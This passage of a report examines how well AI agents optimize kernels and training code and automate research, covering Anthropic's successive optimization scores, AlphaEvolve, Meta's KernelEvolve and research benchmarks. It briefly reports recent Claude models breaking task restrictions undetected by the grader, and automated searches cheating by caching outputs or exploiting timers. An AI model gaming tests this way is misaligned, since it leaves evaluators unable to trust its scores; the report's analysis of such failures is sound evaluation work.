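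Code that companies already use in production is harder to beat. Turing cites FastKernels, a 2026 benchmark from the data company Snowflake that covers 46 model designs inside a serving framework. The strongest agent's code was slightly slower than the production code, running at 0.94 times its speed. NVIDIA's agent had a week to work on a single, very valuable kernel, so its success doesn't show that agents can already match experts across a whole codebase on an ordinary budget.

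### Choosing what to optimize

In all of these contests, the organizers chose which code to speed up. KernelQuest's larger tasks come closest to leaving that choice to the agent, which has to find the slow part of a whole model. In the attention example, every agent found within ten steps that one call took 99.8% of the running time. AMD's *AgentKernelArena* goes a little further by having agents navigate a real codebase on AMD's chips. But an agent can use a profiler only to find where a program spends its time, not to judge whether the program is worth optimizing.

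Whether a program is worth optimizing depends on how long it will run, as in METR's break-even calculation. A $30 optimization that pays off after 27 hours is a waste if researchers drop the idea after ten. Choosing well therefore requires judging whether researchers are likely to keep using an experimental design, which is a research question. If optimization became nearly free, a company could optimize every program without choosing, though it would still have to trust all the new kernels.

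Agents can already make some of the smaller decisions. Kamahori and colleagues at the University of Washington took second place in the contest's human-steered category. In that entry, a person chose which bottleneck to attack and judged when a kernel was correct enough to start optimizing, and gave these directions mostly in single sentences. The team also won a prize for an automatic entry, which had no such direction.

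Hume says that in January 2026 Anthropic's performance engineers were still doing difficult debugging, designing systems, analysing performance, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume says this work is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. The same difficulty keeps it out of contests, so contest results come mainly from the parts of the job that are easiest to score.

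## One company's tests repeated on successive models

Most contests between agents and experts used the models current at the time, with different tasks, chips and baselines, so their results can't be compared to show a trend. Anthropic has tested successive Claude models on the same two optimization tasks since May 2025 and published the scores in its system cards. Because the starting code stays the same, a newer model can't score higher just because its baseline was slower. Google made a similar comparison by running METR's RE-Bench on Gemini 3 Pro and the Gemini 2.5 models, but it covered only two generations.

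### The tasks and the human hours

In the first task, the model receives a kernel and has to make it run as fast as possible. In the second, it receives code that trains a small language model on a CPU, with no GPU, and has to speed up the training while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a miniature version of an experimental research loop. The score for each task is the speedup over the starting code.

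Anthropic also estimates how long a person would need to reach certain speedups:

| Task | Speedup | Estimated human time |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 4 | 1 hour |
| Kernel | 200 | 8 hours |
| Kernel | 300 | 40 hours |
| Training code | 4 | 4 to 8 hours |

By these estimates, a person needs seven hours to raise the kernel score from 4 to 200 and another 32 hours to reach 300. A modest difference in score near the top therefore represents many hours of work. Anthropic doesn't give equivalent hours for scores above 300.

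The hours apply only to this one kernel. Claude Mythos Preview scored 399, well above the mark for a full working week, but Anthropic's staff said one of its weaknesses was managing ambiguous week-long tasks.

### The kernel scores

Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to pass 200, as Anthropic reported in November 2025. Every later model in the table passed 300, although Opus 4.6 did so only with different software.

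| Model | Reported | Best speedup | Estimated human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 252 | between 8 and 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard scaffold | February 2026 | 190 | just under 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, experimental scaffold | February 2026 | 427 | over 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 399 | over 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | by June 2026 | 372 | over 40 hours |
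| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 431 | over 40 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 449 | over 40 hours |

A scaffold is the software that prompts the model and runs its code. Changing the scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's best score, from just under the 8-hour threshold to well over the 40-hour threshold. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were keeping the model from using some of its ability. Because the scores depend on both the model and the scaffold, they are comparable over time only if the scaffold stays the same.

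The kernel task used to have two more versions, which restricted the optimizations a model could use. Anthropic's scaffold repeatedly sent the model prompts asking whether it could do more, and this often led recent models to break the restrictions in ways the grader didn't catch. Anthropic dropped both versions in November 2025 because their scores no longer reliably measured skill.

Each kernel score is also the best of several attempts, and by February 2026 Anthropic was running 30 per test. Suppose one model reaches a speedup of 200 every time, while another averages 150 with a standard deviation of 50. The second model's best of 30 attempts will typically be about 250, so it gets the higher score. But with only one attempt each, the second model would do worse about five times out of six.

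Something similar may have happened with Opus 4.6. Its best attempt with the standard scaffold was slower than Opus 4.5's, but Anthropic described its performance across all attempts as substantially better than earlier models'.

The best attempt is the right measure for a company that can run 30 attempts and reliably pick the fastest correct kernel. But if the hours are for one engineer working on the problem once, this measure favors the model in a comparison with people. A like-for-like comparison would use the best result from 30 engineers.

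### The training scores

For the training task, Anthropic reports the average over about 30 attempts, using the fastest correct version from each. In June 2026 it found that the scores from every earlier run depended partly on the processor used, because the test ran on rented virtual machines that could have any of several types. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) gives new scores for the recent models, all measured on the same type of processor.

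| Model | Score first reported | Score on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 30.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 (corrected from a misprint) | 35.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.9 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | – | 69.6 |
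| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | – | 68.5 |

The overall trend was similar in the rerun on fixed hardware, where the score rose 15-fold from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, compared with 17-fold in the original figures. Comparisons between neighbouring models were much less reliable. Opus 4.7's score rose by 46% in the rerun, and Sonnet 4.6 went from well behind Opus 4.6 to slightly ahead of it.

Anthropic's June table also conflicts with its earlier system cards. The table gives the previously published scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as 30.1 and 42.4, but the models' system cards gave 34 and 51.9, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Outsiders could rerun Sakana's published kernels within days, but Anthropic built these tests for internal use, so finding such errors is mostly up to the company.

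An average score also has a weakness, because it depends on how long a model keeps trying. Opus 4.8 averaged 32.6, far below Opus 4.7's 50.7. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further optimization because it judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so a best-of-30 score would have shown a much smaller drop.

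On fixed hardware, the score doubled about every three months between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. Over the next three months, the best score rose by only 14%, and the best kernel score by 12%. This could mean that the models had stopped getting better at optimization, or that the starting code had little inefficiency left to remove.

Results on a harder version of the training task, which starts from already optimized code and uses a neutral prompt, point to the second explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports a speedup of 14.2 for Opus 5 and 8.4 for Mythos 5 on this version, although the two were within 2% of each other on the original. The original task had probably become too easy to separate them.

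### Why 52 times isn't 52 times in production

The speedup depends on how fast the starting code is. If the starting code takes 520 seconds to train the small model and the AI's version takes 10, the speedup is 52x. An engineering team whose own tuned code takes 12 seconds would get a speedup of only 1.2x by switching to the AI's version.

Anthropic's own results show this effect in the harder version, where starting from optimized code reduced Mythos 5's speedup from 69.6 times to 8.4. If that starting code is the expert's solution, which runs 4 times as fast as the original, then Mythos 5's final code ran about 33 times as fast as the original and Opus 5's about 57 times. The expert's code therefore left plenty of room for improvement. Code that specialists have tuned for months leaves much less. NVIDIA's agent worked on attention kernels for a week and gained at most about 10% over such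 code in its main comparisons.

The task also leaves out much of what makes large training runs hard to speed up. Companies train their main models on thousands of specialized chips that constantly exchange data, while this program trains a small model on a CPU. Anthropic warns against reading the score as a real-world training speedup. It recommends comparing the models with one another and with a skilled person, who needs four to eight hours to reach a score of 4.

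Based on that comparison, Anthropic says that Claude has become "superhuman" at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment. The models are certainly much faster than a person at this task. But the human figure comes from less than a day's work, and people can improve a great deal with more time. On the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a person reaches a speedup of 4 after one hour and 200 after eight. The human speedup of 4 on the training task is therefore a poor guide to what an engineer could reach in a week, and it doesn't show that the models can write faster training code than the best people can.

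### When passing stopped being informative

Anthropic built these tests to rule out that a model could do AI research by itself, which might make progress too fast for the company to assess the risks of each new model. Its safety policy therefore set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model that can't speed up a kernel surely can't do that job, so failing the tests was good evidence that a model was below the threshold. Passing was only weak evidence that it was above, because a model could be excellent at speeding up kernels and poor at the rest of the job.

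The tests worked this way only briefly. The pass mark on the training task was an average speedup of 4. Opus 4 missed it in May 2025, apparently by a small margin, since it scored 3.95 in a rerun. Sonnet 4.5 passed, and Opus 4.5 scored four times the pass mark. Opus 4.5 also passed the kernel task, averaging above the pass mark of 100.

Anthropic responded that the tests covered little of the job. They were short tasks a junior researcher might get on any day, whereas the whole job involves long projects and working with other people. For Opus 4.5, the company also relied on a survey of employees who used Claude heavily. By February 2026, Anthropic considered most of its automated tests saturated, meaning the models' scores were too high to rule anything out. It relied mainly on another staff survey for its decision about Opus 4.6, and said the model was in a "gray zone" where the danger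 was hard to rule out cleanly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release that model but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. The criticism has some force, because Anthropic can compare a speedup with a pass mark set in advance, while a survey answer depends on who answers and how they understand the question. Still, keeping the old tests would have been worse, because they no longer provided any information about the models that mattered.

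By April 2026 Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. This is a higher bar than doing one entry-level job, so a high kernel score is even weaker evidence that a model has reached it. To assess Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied most on its staff's experience of using the model and on an index that tracks overall capability across many benchmarks. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

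Anthropic kept publishing the optimization scores for comparison until July. The July results suggest that these scores track other skills poorly. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on the kernel task and the harder training task but did worse at forecasting time series and writing a compiler, even though all four tasks are scored automatically. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it can't settle the matter.

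In September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) left out the old tests and reported a replacement called CoBench. Each CoBench problem is a fault that Anthropic's engineers once diagnosed. The tested model gets the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages as they stood at the time, and has to find the cause. Another model grades the answer against the engineers' diagnosis, which the tested model can't see. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, slightly behind Opus 5 and somewhat ahead of Mythos 5.

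CoBench is much closer to real work than speeding up a single program, because the model has to search a large, messy record with no timer to show whether it is making progress. But a model's judgment is a less dependable score than a running time, and the ranking doesn't match the experience of Anthropic's staff, who find Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work. CoBench also doesn't test the choice of research questions, because someone had already picked each problem as worth solving. Like the old tests, it can only rule things out, and it will stop doing so once models score above 85%.

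METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 for the same system card suggest that optimization scores don't capture all the skills AI research requires. The model did markedly better than Opus 5 on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest in training a small language model quickly. It was still below expert level on an open-ended research report and on judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that current models are especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success and plentiful feedback, and that much of AI research has neither. It also thought that Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for tasks like the speedrun. If so, part of the rise in such scores comes from that training, and would carry over to other research only as far as the same skills apply there.

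## Results from deployed systems

Anthropic's two optimization tasks use small programs that nobody depends on. Production code is a harder test because a faster kernel has to work on whatever inputs arrive, keep working when the model or chip changes, and save time in a system that does many other things.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The fullest public account concerns AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the blocks of code it may change, and writes a function that scores any version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

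1. The system draws a parent program from its database, plus a few other past programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt with their scores and any background notes from the engineer.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro occasional better ones.
4. Evaluators run the edited program on a small test, and on larger ones only if it does well.
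5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

The database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, to prevent the search from refining only one idea, as sankalp's contest agent did. A run needs thousands of proposals, and evaluating one can take around 100 hours of computing. This is far more than timing a kernel takes, but only about a thirtieth of the computing for the data-filtering trial described earlier.

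### What Google gained

AlphaEvolve was used to speed up a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The best tile size for the kernel depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule, and each version was scored by the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of them in the search and kept the rest for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of that time.

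Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the machines that could take each job. Google scored candidate formulas in a simulator, tested the best one on newer data and then rolled it out everywhere. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

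Tuning tile sizes and Borg's scheduling formula doesn't depend on the weakest premise of the theoretical argument, that a checker can recognize a correct program. Tile sizes change how a kernel divides up its work but leave its operation the same, and the scheduling formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad proposal could waste time or capacity but couldn't give a wrong answer, so the search had little opportunity to exploit errors in a correctness check.

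AlphaEvolve also edited the low-level code that a compiler had produced for a model Google runs on GPUs, making the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps around it 15% faster. A program compared each proposed version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues say that Google deployed the tile rule and the scheduling formula, but they don't say whether it deployed this kernel.

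Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that engineers now regularly use the system to design the next TPUs. It also found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months, and reduced extra writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Klarna, a payments company and outside customer, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

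### Meta and OpenAI

Meta runs more than 1,500 ranking models on NVIDIA, AMD and its own MTIA chips, so it needs thousands of kernel variants. Meta's engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026) and a longer paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), describe the agent system that now writes many of them. An engineer names the operation, the chip and the performance goal. The system then searches through hundreds of versions, using profiler output and a library of hardware documents. It needs the documents because MTIA is proprietary and public models have never trained on code for it.

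Fixed code compares each kernel with a PyTorch reference. But the language model writes the reference and the test inputs in the same file as the kernel, so one misunderstanding of the task could affect all three.

Meta reports over 60% more inference throughput for an ads model on NVIDIA GPUs, compared with a version that already used torch.compile and vendor libraries. On MTIA, Meta's own chip, another ads model gained over 25% in training throughput. Both gains are for whole models and are far larger than Google's 1%.

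The type of model probably explains part of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues found that new kernels can affect far more of a recommendation model's running time (58% in their example) than of a language model's. A 60% rise in throughput means 37.5% less time per request. If Meta's kernels affected 58% of the running time, they would have to be about 2.8 times as fast as the old ones, within the range of 2 to 4 that *KernelEvolve* gives for one important ranking kernel. The models and chips differ, so this is only a rough check, but it makes Meta's figure believable.

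OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously rewrote and optimized our production kernels" and helped redesign how the company spreads traffic across its servers. OpenAI says this worked partly because it had deliberately trained GPT-5.6, a leading general model, to write and improve kernels in Triton.

### Forty-five experiments at AMD

*Performance Profiling on AMD GPUs* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes a smaller project in which it is clearer who did what. Over 45 experiments, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 sped up a program on an AMD chip. The program solves differential equations, but optimizing it is much like optimizing AI code.

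At the start, the developer required the agent to match the original output to within one part in a trillion in every version, undo any change that didn't help, and log each result with an explanation based on profiler data. The agent could stop after five failures in a row (later ten). The running time fell from 46.7 seconds to 1.65 in about four working days, a 28.3-fold speedup.

Within those rules the agent worked largely alone. It noticed that the program kept fetching unchanging values from main memory, moved one array of them into fast memory, and then did the same for others without further suggestions. Eight of the first 19 experiments supplied nearly all of that phase's gain, and one cut the running time by 37.7%. The eight-of-19 figure is the closest any of these reports comes to an acceptance rate. Google's and Meta's accounts don't give the share of proposals that engineers accepted.

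The developer made every final commit and decided when to stop. The failure counter never ended a phase. At one point the developer paused the search because every timing used the same problem size, and the program might have become fast only at that size. Near the end, two experiments in a row made the program slower, and the agent was preparing a third when the developer wrote, "actually abandon this." Both decisions required someone to question the search itself, which the agent didn't do in response to the timings.

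| Project | Who chose the target | Protection against wrong results | Human review described | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini kernel | AlphaEvolve's developers | the search could change only tile sizes | none | 1% less training time |
| Google: scheduling | AlphaEvolve's developers | the formula only ranks suitable machines | none | 0.7% of computing resources |
| Google: attention kernel | AlphaEvolve's developers | random inputs | experts checked the final code | 32% for the kernel; no system figure |
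| Meta: ads models | an engineer | comparison with PyTorch | none | over 60% (inference) and 25% (training) in throughput |
| AMD: equation solver | the developer | comparison with the original output | developer reviewed and committed changes | 28.3-fold speedup |

People chose what to optimize in every case. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* quotes Alexander Novikov of the AlphaEvolve team: "We try to identify critical pieces that can be accelerated." A profiler could identify some of these pieces, so people may be choosing them more out of habit than necessity.

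Writing the scoring function may be harder to automate. Google Cloud, which now sells access to AlphaEvolve, asks customers to supply their own. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. The study doesn't cover production kernels, where a slow reference program already supplies much of the specification. For work without such a reference, preparation could easily take months, compared with days for the search.

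### Why a fast kernel can do little for the system

The simplest reason is that something else becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* describes this happening with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that ran so quickly that users were waiting for the CPUs that handle requests, even after engineers had improved the time to first token by nearly 45%. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA Dynamo* reports a similar problem in software that routes requests between GPUs. The routing work grows with the number and length of active conversations, so faster kernels don't reduce it.

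Varied inputs also reduce the gain. *KernelEvolve* describes a one-dimensional convolution kernel that the system tuned for one of Meta's ads models. On the main production shape, the kernel ran 1.62 times as fast as engineers' usual workaround in PyTorch. On three shapes it wasn't tuned for, it ran at 1.41, 0.91 and 0.49 times the workaround's speed. Meta therefore keeps the old code and switches to it whenever the new kernel would be slower. If the tuned shape accounted for half of the old running time and the rest fell back to the old code, the overall speedup would be 1.24 times.

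New hardware can reverse a result. For an operation that converts ID numbers into table positions, Meta's generated kernel was 4.07 times as fast as PyTorch on one generation of MTIA with the largest batch of data. On the next generation, the generated kernel took 25% longer than PyTorch on the same batch, because PyTorch had become much faster. *KernelEvolve* puts the hardware cycle at 12 to 18 months and the expert effort needed for each kernel on each platform at two to eight weeks. Automation makes it practical to repeat the work, but someone still has to maintain the tests, the fallback code and the rules for switching between versions.

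Small numerical errors are harder to rule out in long training runs. Meta accepted relative differences of up to 0.05% for the convolution, plus a small absolute allowance. A kernel that made every number 0.05% too large would pass, but 100 such layers in a row would make the numbers about 5% too large. Normalization in real models would cancel this error, but not every bias. The AMD solver takes many thousands of steps per run, so comparing its final output also tested for accumulated error, but a training run of several weeks is too long to repeat just to test a kernel.

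Sometimes having a kernel at all matters more than how fast it runs. If an MTIA chip lacks a kernel for one step of preparing the data, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. In one production model, this raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 milliseconds to 97. Even a mediocre kernel would remove the extra trip across the network, and current models are more reliable at writing correct kernels than fast ones.

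### What the companies don't publish

Companies choose which results to publish, and they have little reason to announce failures. A company that tried 200 kernels and deployed ten could publish the same successes as one that tried twelve and deployed ten. Sitaraman's account is unusual because it describes failed experiments, but it covers only one program.

The claimed savings in labor are weaker evidence than the speedups, because nobody gave the same kernels to a comparable group of engineers. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve replaced months of kernel work with days, while Google DeepMind (2025) says of the same result that it replaced weeks of work. Sitaraman's estimate that the AMD project would otherwise have taken weeks to months is also a judgment. These comparisons may leave out the time people spent preparing the scores and tests, some of which an engineer working by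 hand would also need.

Meta's post also makes stronger claims than its paper. The post describes the correctness check as bitwise, meaning that every digit must match, while the paper describes numerical tolerances. The post says that all 250 KernelBench kernels were faster than PyTorch, while the paper says only that they passed and were correct. These differences don't cast much doubt on the deployments themselves, since Google measured its scheduler in use and Meta reports gains for whole models. But they are a reason to trust measured speedups more than general claims about replacing experts.

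Companies can also automate work beyond kernels, at least in part. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that proposes hypotheses about ads models, launches training runs and learns from the results over days or weeks. Meta says the agent doubled the average accuracy improvement over a baseline across six models, but people still oversee the key strategic decisions. The trials take much longer than timing a kernel, but the agent still has a score to improve because Meta can measure how well a model predicts what users do.

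## Experiments on open-ended research tasks

Other experiments test AI on tasks that are even less like kernel optimization than the work of Meta's agent for ads models. These tasks have slower feedback, noisier scores or no agreed score. If success at optimization predicts the automation of research, AI should also be doing well on these tasks, or at least catching up.

### One system, three records

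In June 2026 the company Recursive published results from an automated research system that had set records on three benchmarks. One was the kernel benchmark SOL-ExecBench, and the other two involve training small language models. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, contestants try to train a model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time. In NanoChat Autoresearch, the goal is to train the best model possible with a fixed amount of compute.

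Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the system cut the speedrun record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a 1.03x speedup. It also lowered NanoChat's score, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text (lower is better), from 0.9372 to 0.9109. Both changes are just under 3%, but the NanoChat result is a much bigger advance because late in training even a small improvement in the score takes a lot of computing. With the new recipe, the model reaches the old score 1.3 times as fast. People had been competing on the speedrun since 2024, which probably left less to gain there.

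*Recursive AI's First Results* (besthub.dev) reports an average score of 0.754 for the kernels, on a scale where 1 is the hardware limit. This reportedly closed 18% of the remaining gap to that limit, which would put the previous best at about 0.70.

These results suggest that AI's success with kernels doesn't depend on trials lasting minutes or a reference program that defines the right answer. A speedrun trial is a whole training run, and the new recipe doesn't have to reproduce the old model's outputs. But Recursive chose the three benchmarks partly because they have clear metrics, fairly little noise and checks that it could harden against cheating. The results therefore show that the same method works on several kinds of scored task, but not whether it would work without a score. Using one method for all three also doesn't mean that progress on kernels helped with the training recipes.

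Besthub.dev reports cheating on all three benchmarks, most of all on the kernels, where some submissions saved outputs, kept data between runs or exploited the timer. Recursive used human feedback and AI to make its automatic checks stricter as the search got better at evading them.

### Ten thousand training runs

Another version of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds, so faster kernels don't help and the task is further from performance engineering. Contestants can change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's parameters), its schedules, the starting parameters and some settings, so they have to make the model learn more from each step.

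Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two coding agents, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7, work on this version for two weeks using idle chips. Together they did about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the Opus agent got down to 2,930.

That is an improvement of 2%, small enough for luck to matter, as in the repeated kernel timings at Anthropic. If one unchanged recipe were run 10,000 times with a standard deviation of 16 steps, the best run would typically show a false gain of 60 steps. This overstates the risk, because the agents were trying different recipes. Repeating the winning recipe 30 times would test whether the gain was luck. At the average of 1.4 GPU-hours per run, that would take about 42 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of what the search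 used.

Prime Intellect's later and larger comparison, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 attempts at the same task by 18 models. The models' performance varied widely, but none of them came up with a fundamentally new method. Human contestants in the same speedrun did so in 2024, when they developed Muon, an optimizer that AI companies have since used to train very large models. But that was one invention in about two years of human effort, so 153 attempts of up to eight days each might easily have produced none even if the models were as inventive as the contestants.

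These experiments already take a lot of computing. An eight-day attempt on eight H200s uses 1,536 GPU-hours, and running several attempts with each of several models multiplies that. Prime Intellect points out that Anthropic's training task runs on a CPU, and that OpenAI's version of the speedrun uses one H100 for less than a day. An agent given a thousandth of the computing that real research needs may never reach the point where choosing experiments well matters.

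### Reproducing and improving on published work

Reproducing a known result is even less like kernel optimization. The goal is clear, but the agent has to work out what the original researchers did, and a grader has to judge how much of their work the agent reproduced correctly.

OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the authors' code. The papers' authors helped break the papers down into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model grades each attempt against them. The best agent at the time, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. OpenAI also tested people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning on three of the papers. They scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. o1 was ahead in the early hours and then stopped improving, as the agents on RE-Bench did.

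*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* uses the NanoGPT contest to test reproduction without a human or AI grader. It has 19 tasks, each based on one record. The agent gets the previous record's training script and tries to match the next record, with or without a hint. The hints range from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) to a description in the style of a research paper. The score is

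share of speedup recovered = (previous record's time − agent's time) ÷ (previous record's time − next record's time)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent's script takes 9, the agent has recovered half of the speedup. In 2025 the best agents recovered less than a fifth of the speedup without hints, and less than half when given a written description of the idea behind it. Comparing the two conditions separates coming up with an idea from making it work, and the agents were weak at both.

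MLRC-Bench, also from 2025, tests whether agents can find better methods. It takes seven problems from machine-learning research competitions and measures how much of the gap an agent closes between the organizers' baseline and the best human entry. The best agent closed 9.3%. A language model also rated how innovative the agents' ideas were, but its ratings were a poor guide to how well the ideas worked.

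All of these scores come from models several generations old. On CORE-Bench, an easier test in which agents rerun a published paper's code and data, Anthropic says that AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect scores fifteen months later. Results have changed even more on the speedrun, which had looked like a serious obstacle. In 2025, agents couldn't reliably recreate old records from a description, but by mid-2026 their successors were setting new ones. Those successors also had far more computing power, so better models are only part of the explanation.

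### An open problem with a score

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings with each other.

Anthropic could score the work because the problem has natural lower and upper reference points: the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap between them that it recovers, much as on RE-Bench.

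Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers. A method that recovers 23% of the gap brings the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people would have worked in a normal week. But their computing cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour, which is less than most AI companies would pay for the researchers' time. For a company deciding how to spend its budget, cost is more relevant than hours worked.

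The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. Small-scale tests of data and design ideas have the same weakness, so an agent that optimizes its score on such tests for 800 hours is likely to find some methods that fail at scale.

People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic says that people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction, and that the agents designed every experiment themselves. Kernel writing involves little experiment design, so this is evidence of wider ability. But much of the difficulty in an open problem can lie in finding a measurable version of it that is still worth solving. People had already done that here, and what remained was closer to a very hard optimization task.

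A smaller test of Mythos Preview is open to a similar objection. Evaluators gave the model a research task whose solution nobody had published, so it couldn't have learned the answer in training. It found four of the five key insights. But the evaluators warned that solutions to the task were unusually easy to verify, so the model could have reached some of them by trial and error.

### Choosing what to do next

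Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment directly, using records of its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. In these sessions, researchers investigated problems such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the tested model had chosen the better next step.

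Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, a difference of 13 percentage points is about twice its standard error, so the improvement is probably real but its size is quite uncertain.

The percentages cover only cases in which the human choice had gone badly, so a model could win just by suggesting an unremarkable step that avoided the detour. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

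The two sets together give a rough idea of what would happen if a model made every decision. Let d be the share of a researcher's steps that are detours, and suppose that all the others are strong. Then

share of steps on which the model does better = 0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

If one step in five is a detour, the model does better on 29% of steps. It would do better on more than half only if over 68% of the researcher's steps were detours. This estimate is crude because many real steps are neither strong nor detours, and it doesn't account for how much each step matters. A single detour can waste several days, so a model that does better on only 29% of steps could still save time overall.

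Mythos Preview might be useful sooner as an adviser, if it could recognize when a researcher was about to go wrong. The experiment doesn't test that, because Anthropic identified the detours from how the sessions ended. The experiment also concerns fairly small decisions. The researcher had already decided that the crash was worth investigating, and the session was short enough for a judge to see the outcome.

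### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

The best evidence on larger decisions, such as which idea to spend months on, comes from two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In the first, from 2024, expert reviewers who didn't know who had written each idea rated the AI's research ideas about language models as more novel than those of human experts.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up by having people carry out the ideas. The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI's earlier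 lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

Expert ratings of written research proposals are an unreliable test of the ideas, and they err in the AI's favour. MLRC-Bench found the same weakness in a language model's ratings of innovation. A company that had a model write 10,000 proposals and picked the ones reviewers liked best would mostly select for what impresses reviewers. The alternative is to carry out the ideas, and testing 43 of them took more than 4,300 hours of expert work.

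The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are. Its finding about reviewers doesn't depend on the model in the same way. If anything, newer models probably write more persuasive proposals.

A program might be able to test the ideas if people are too slow. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an automated executor, a system that turns a written idea into code and runs the experiment on GPUs. The executor implemented a large fraction of the ideas that leading models proposed for training a small language model from scratch and for improving a trained model's answers.

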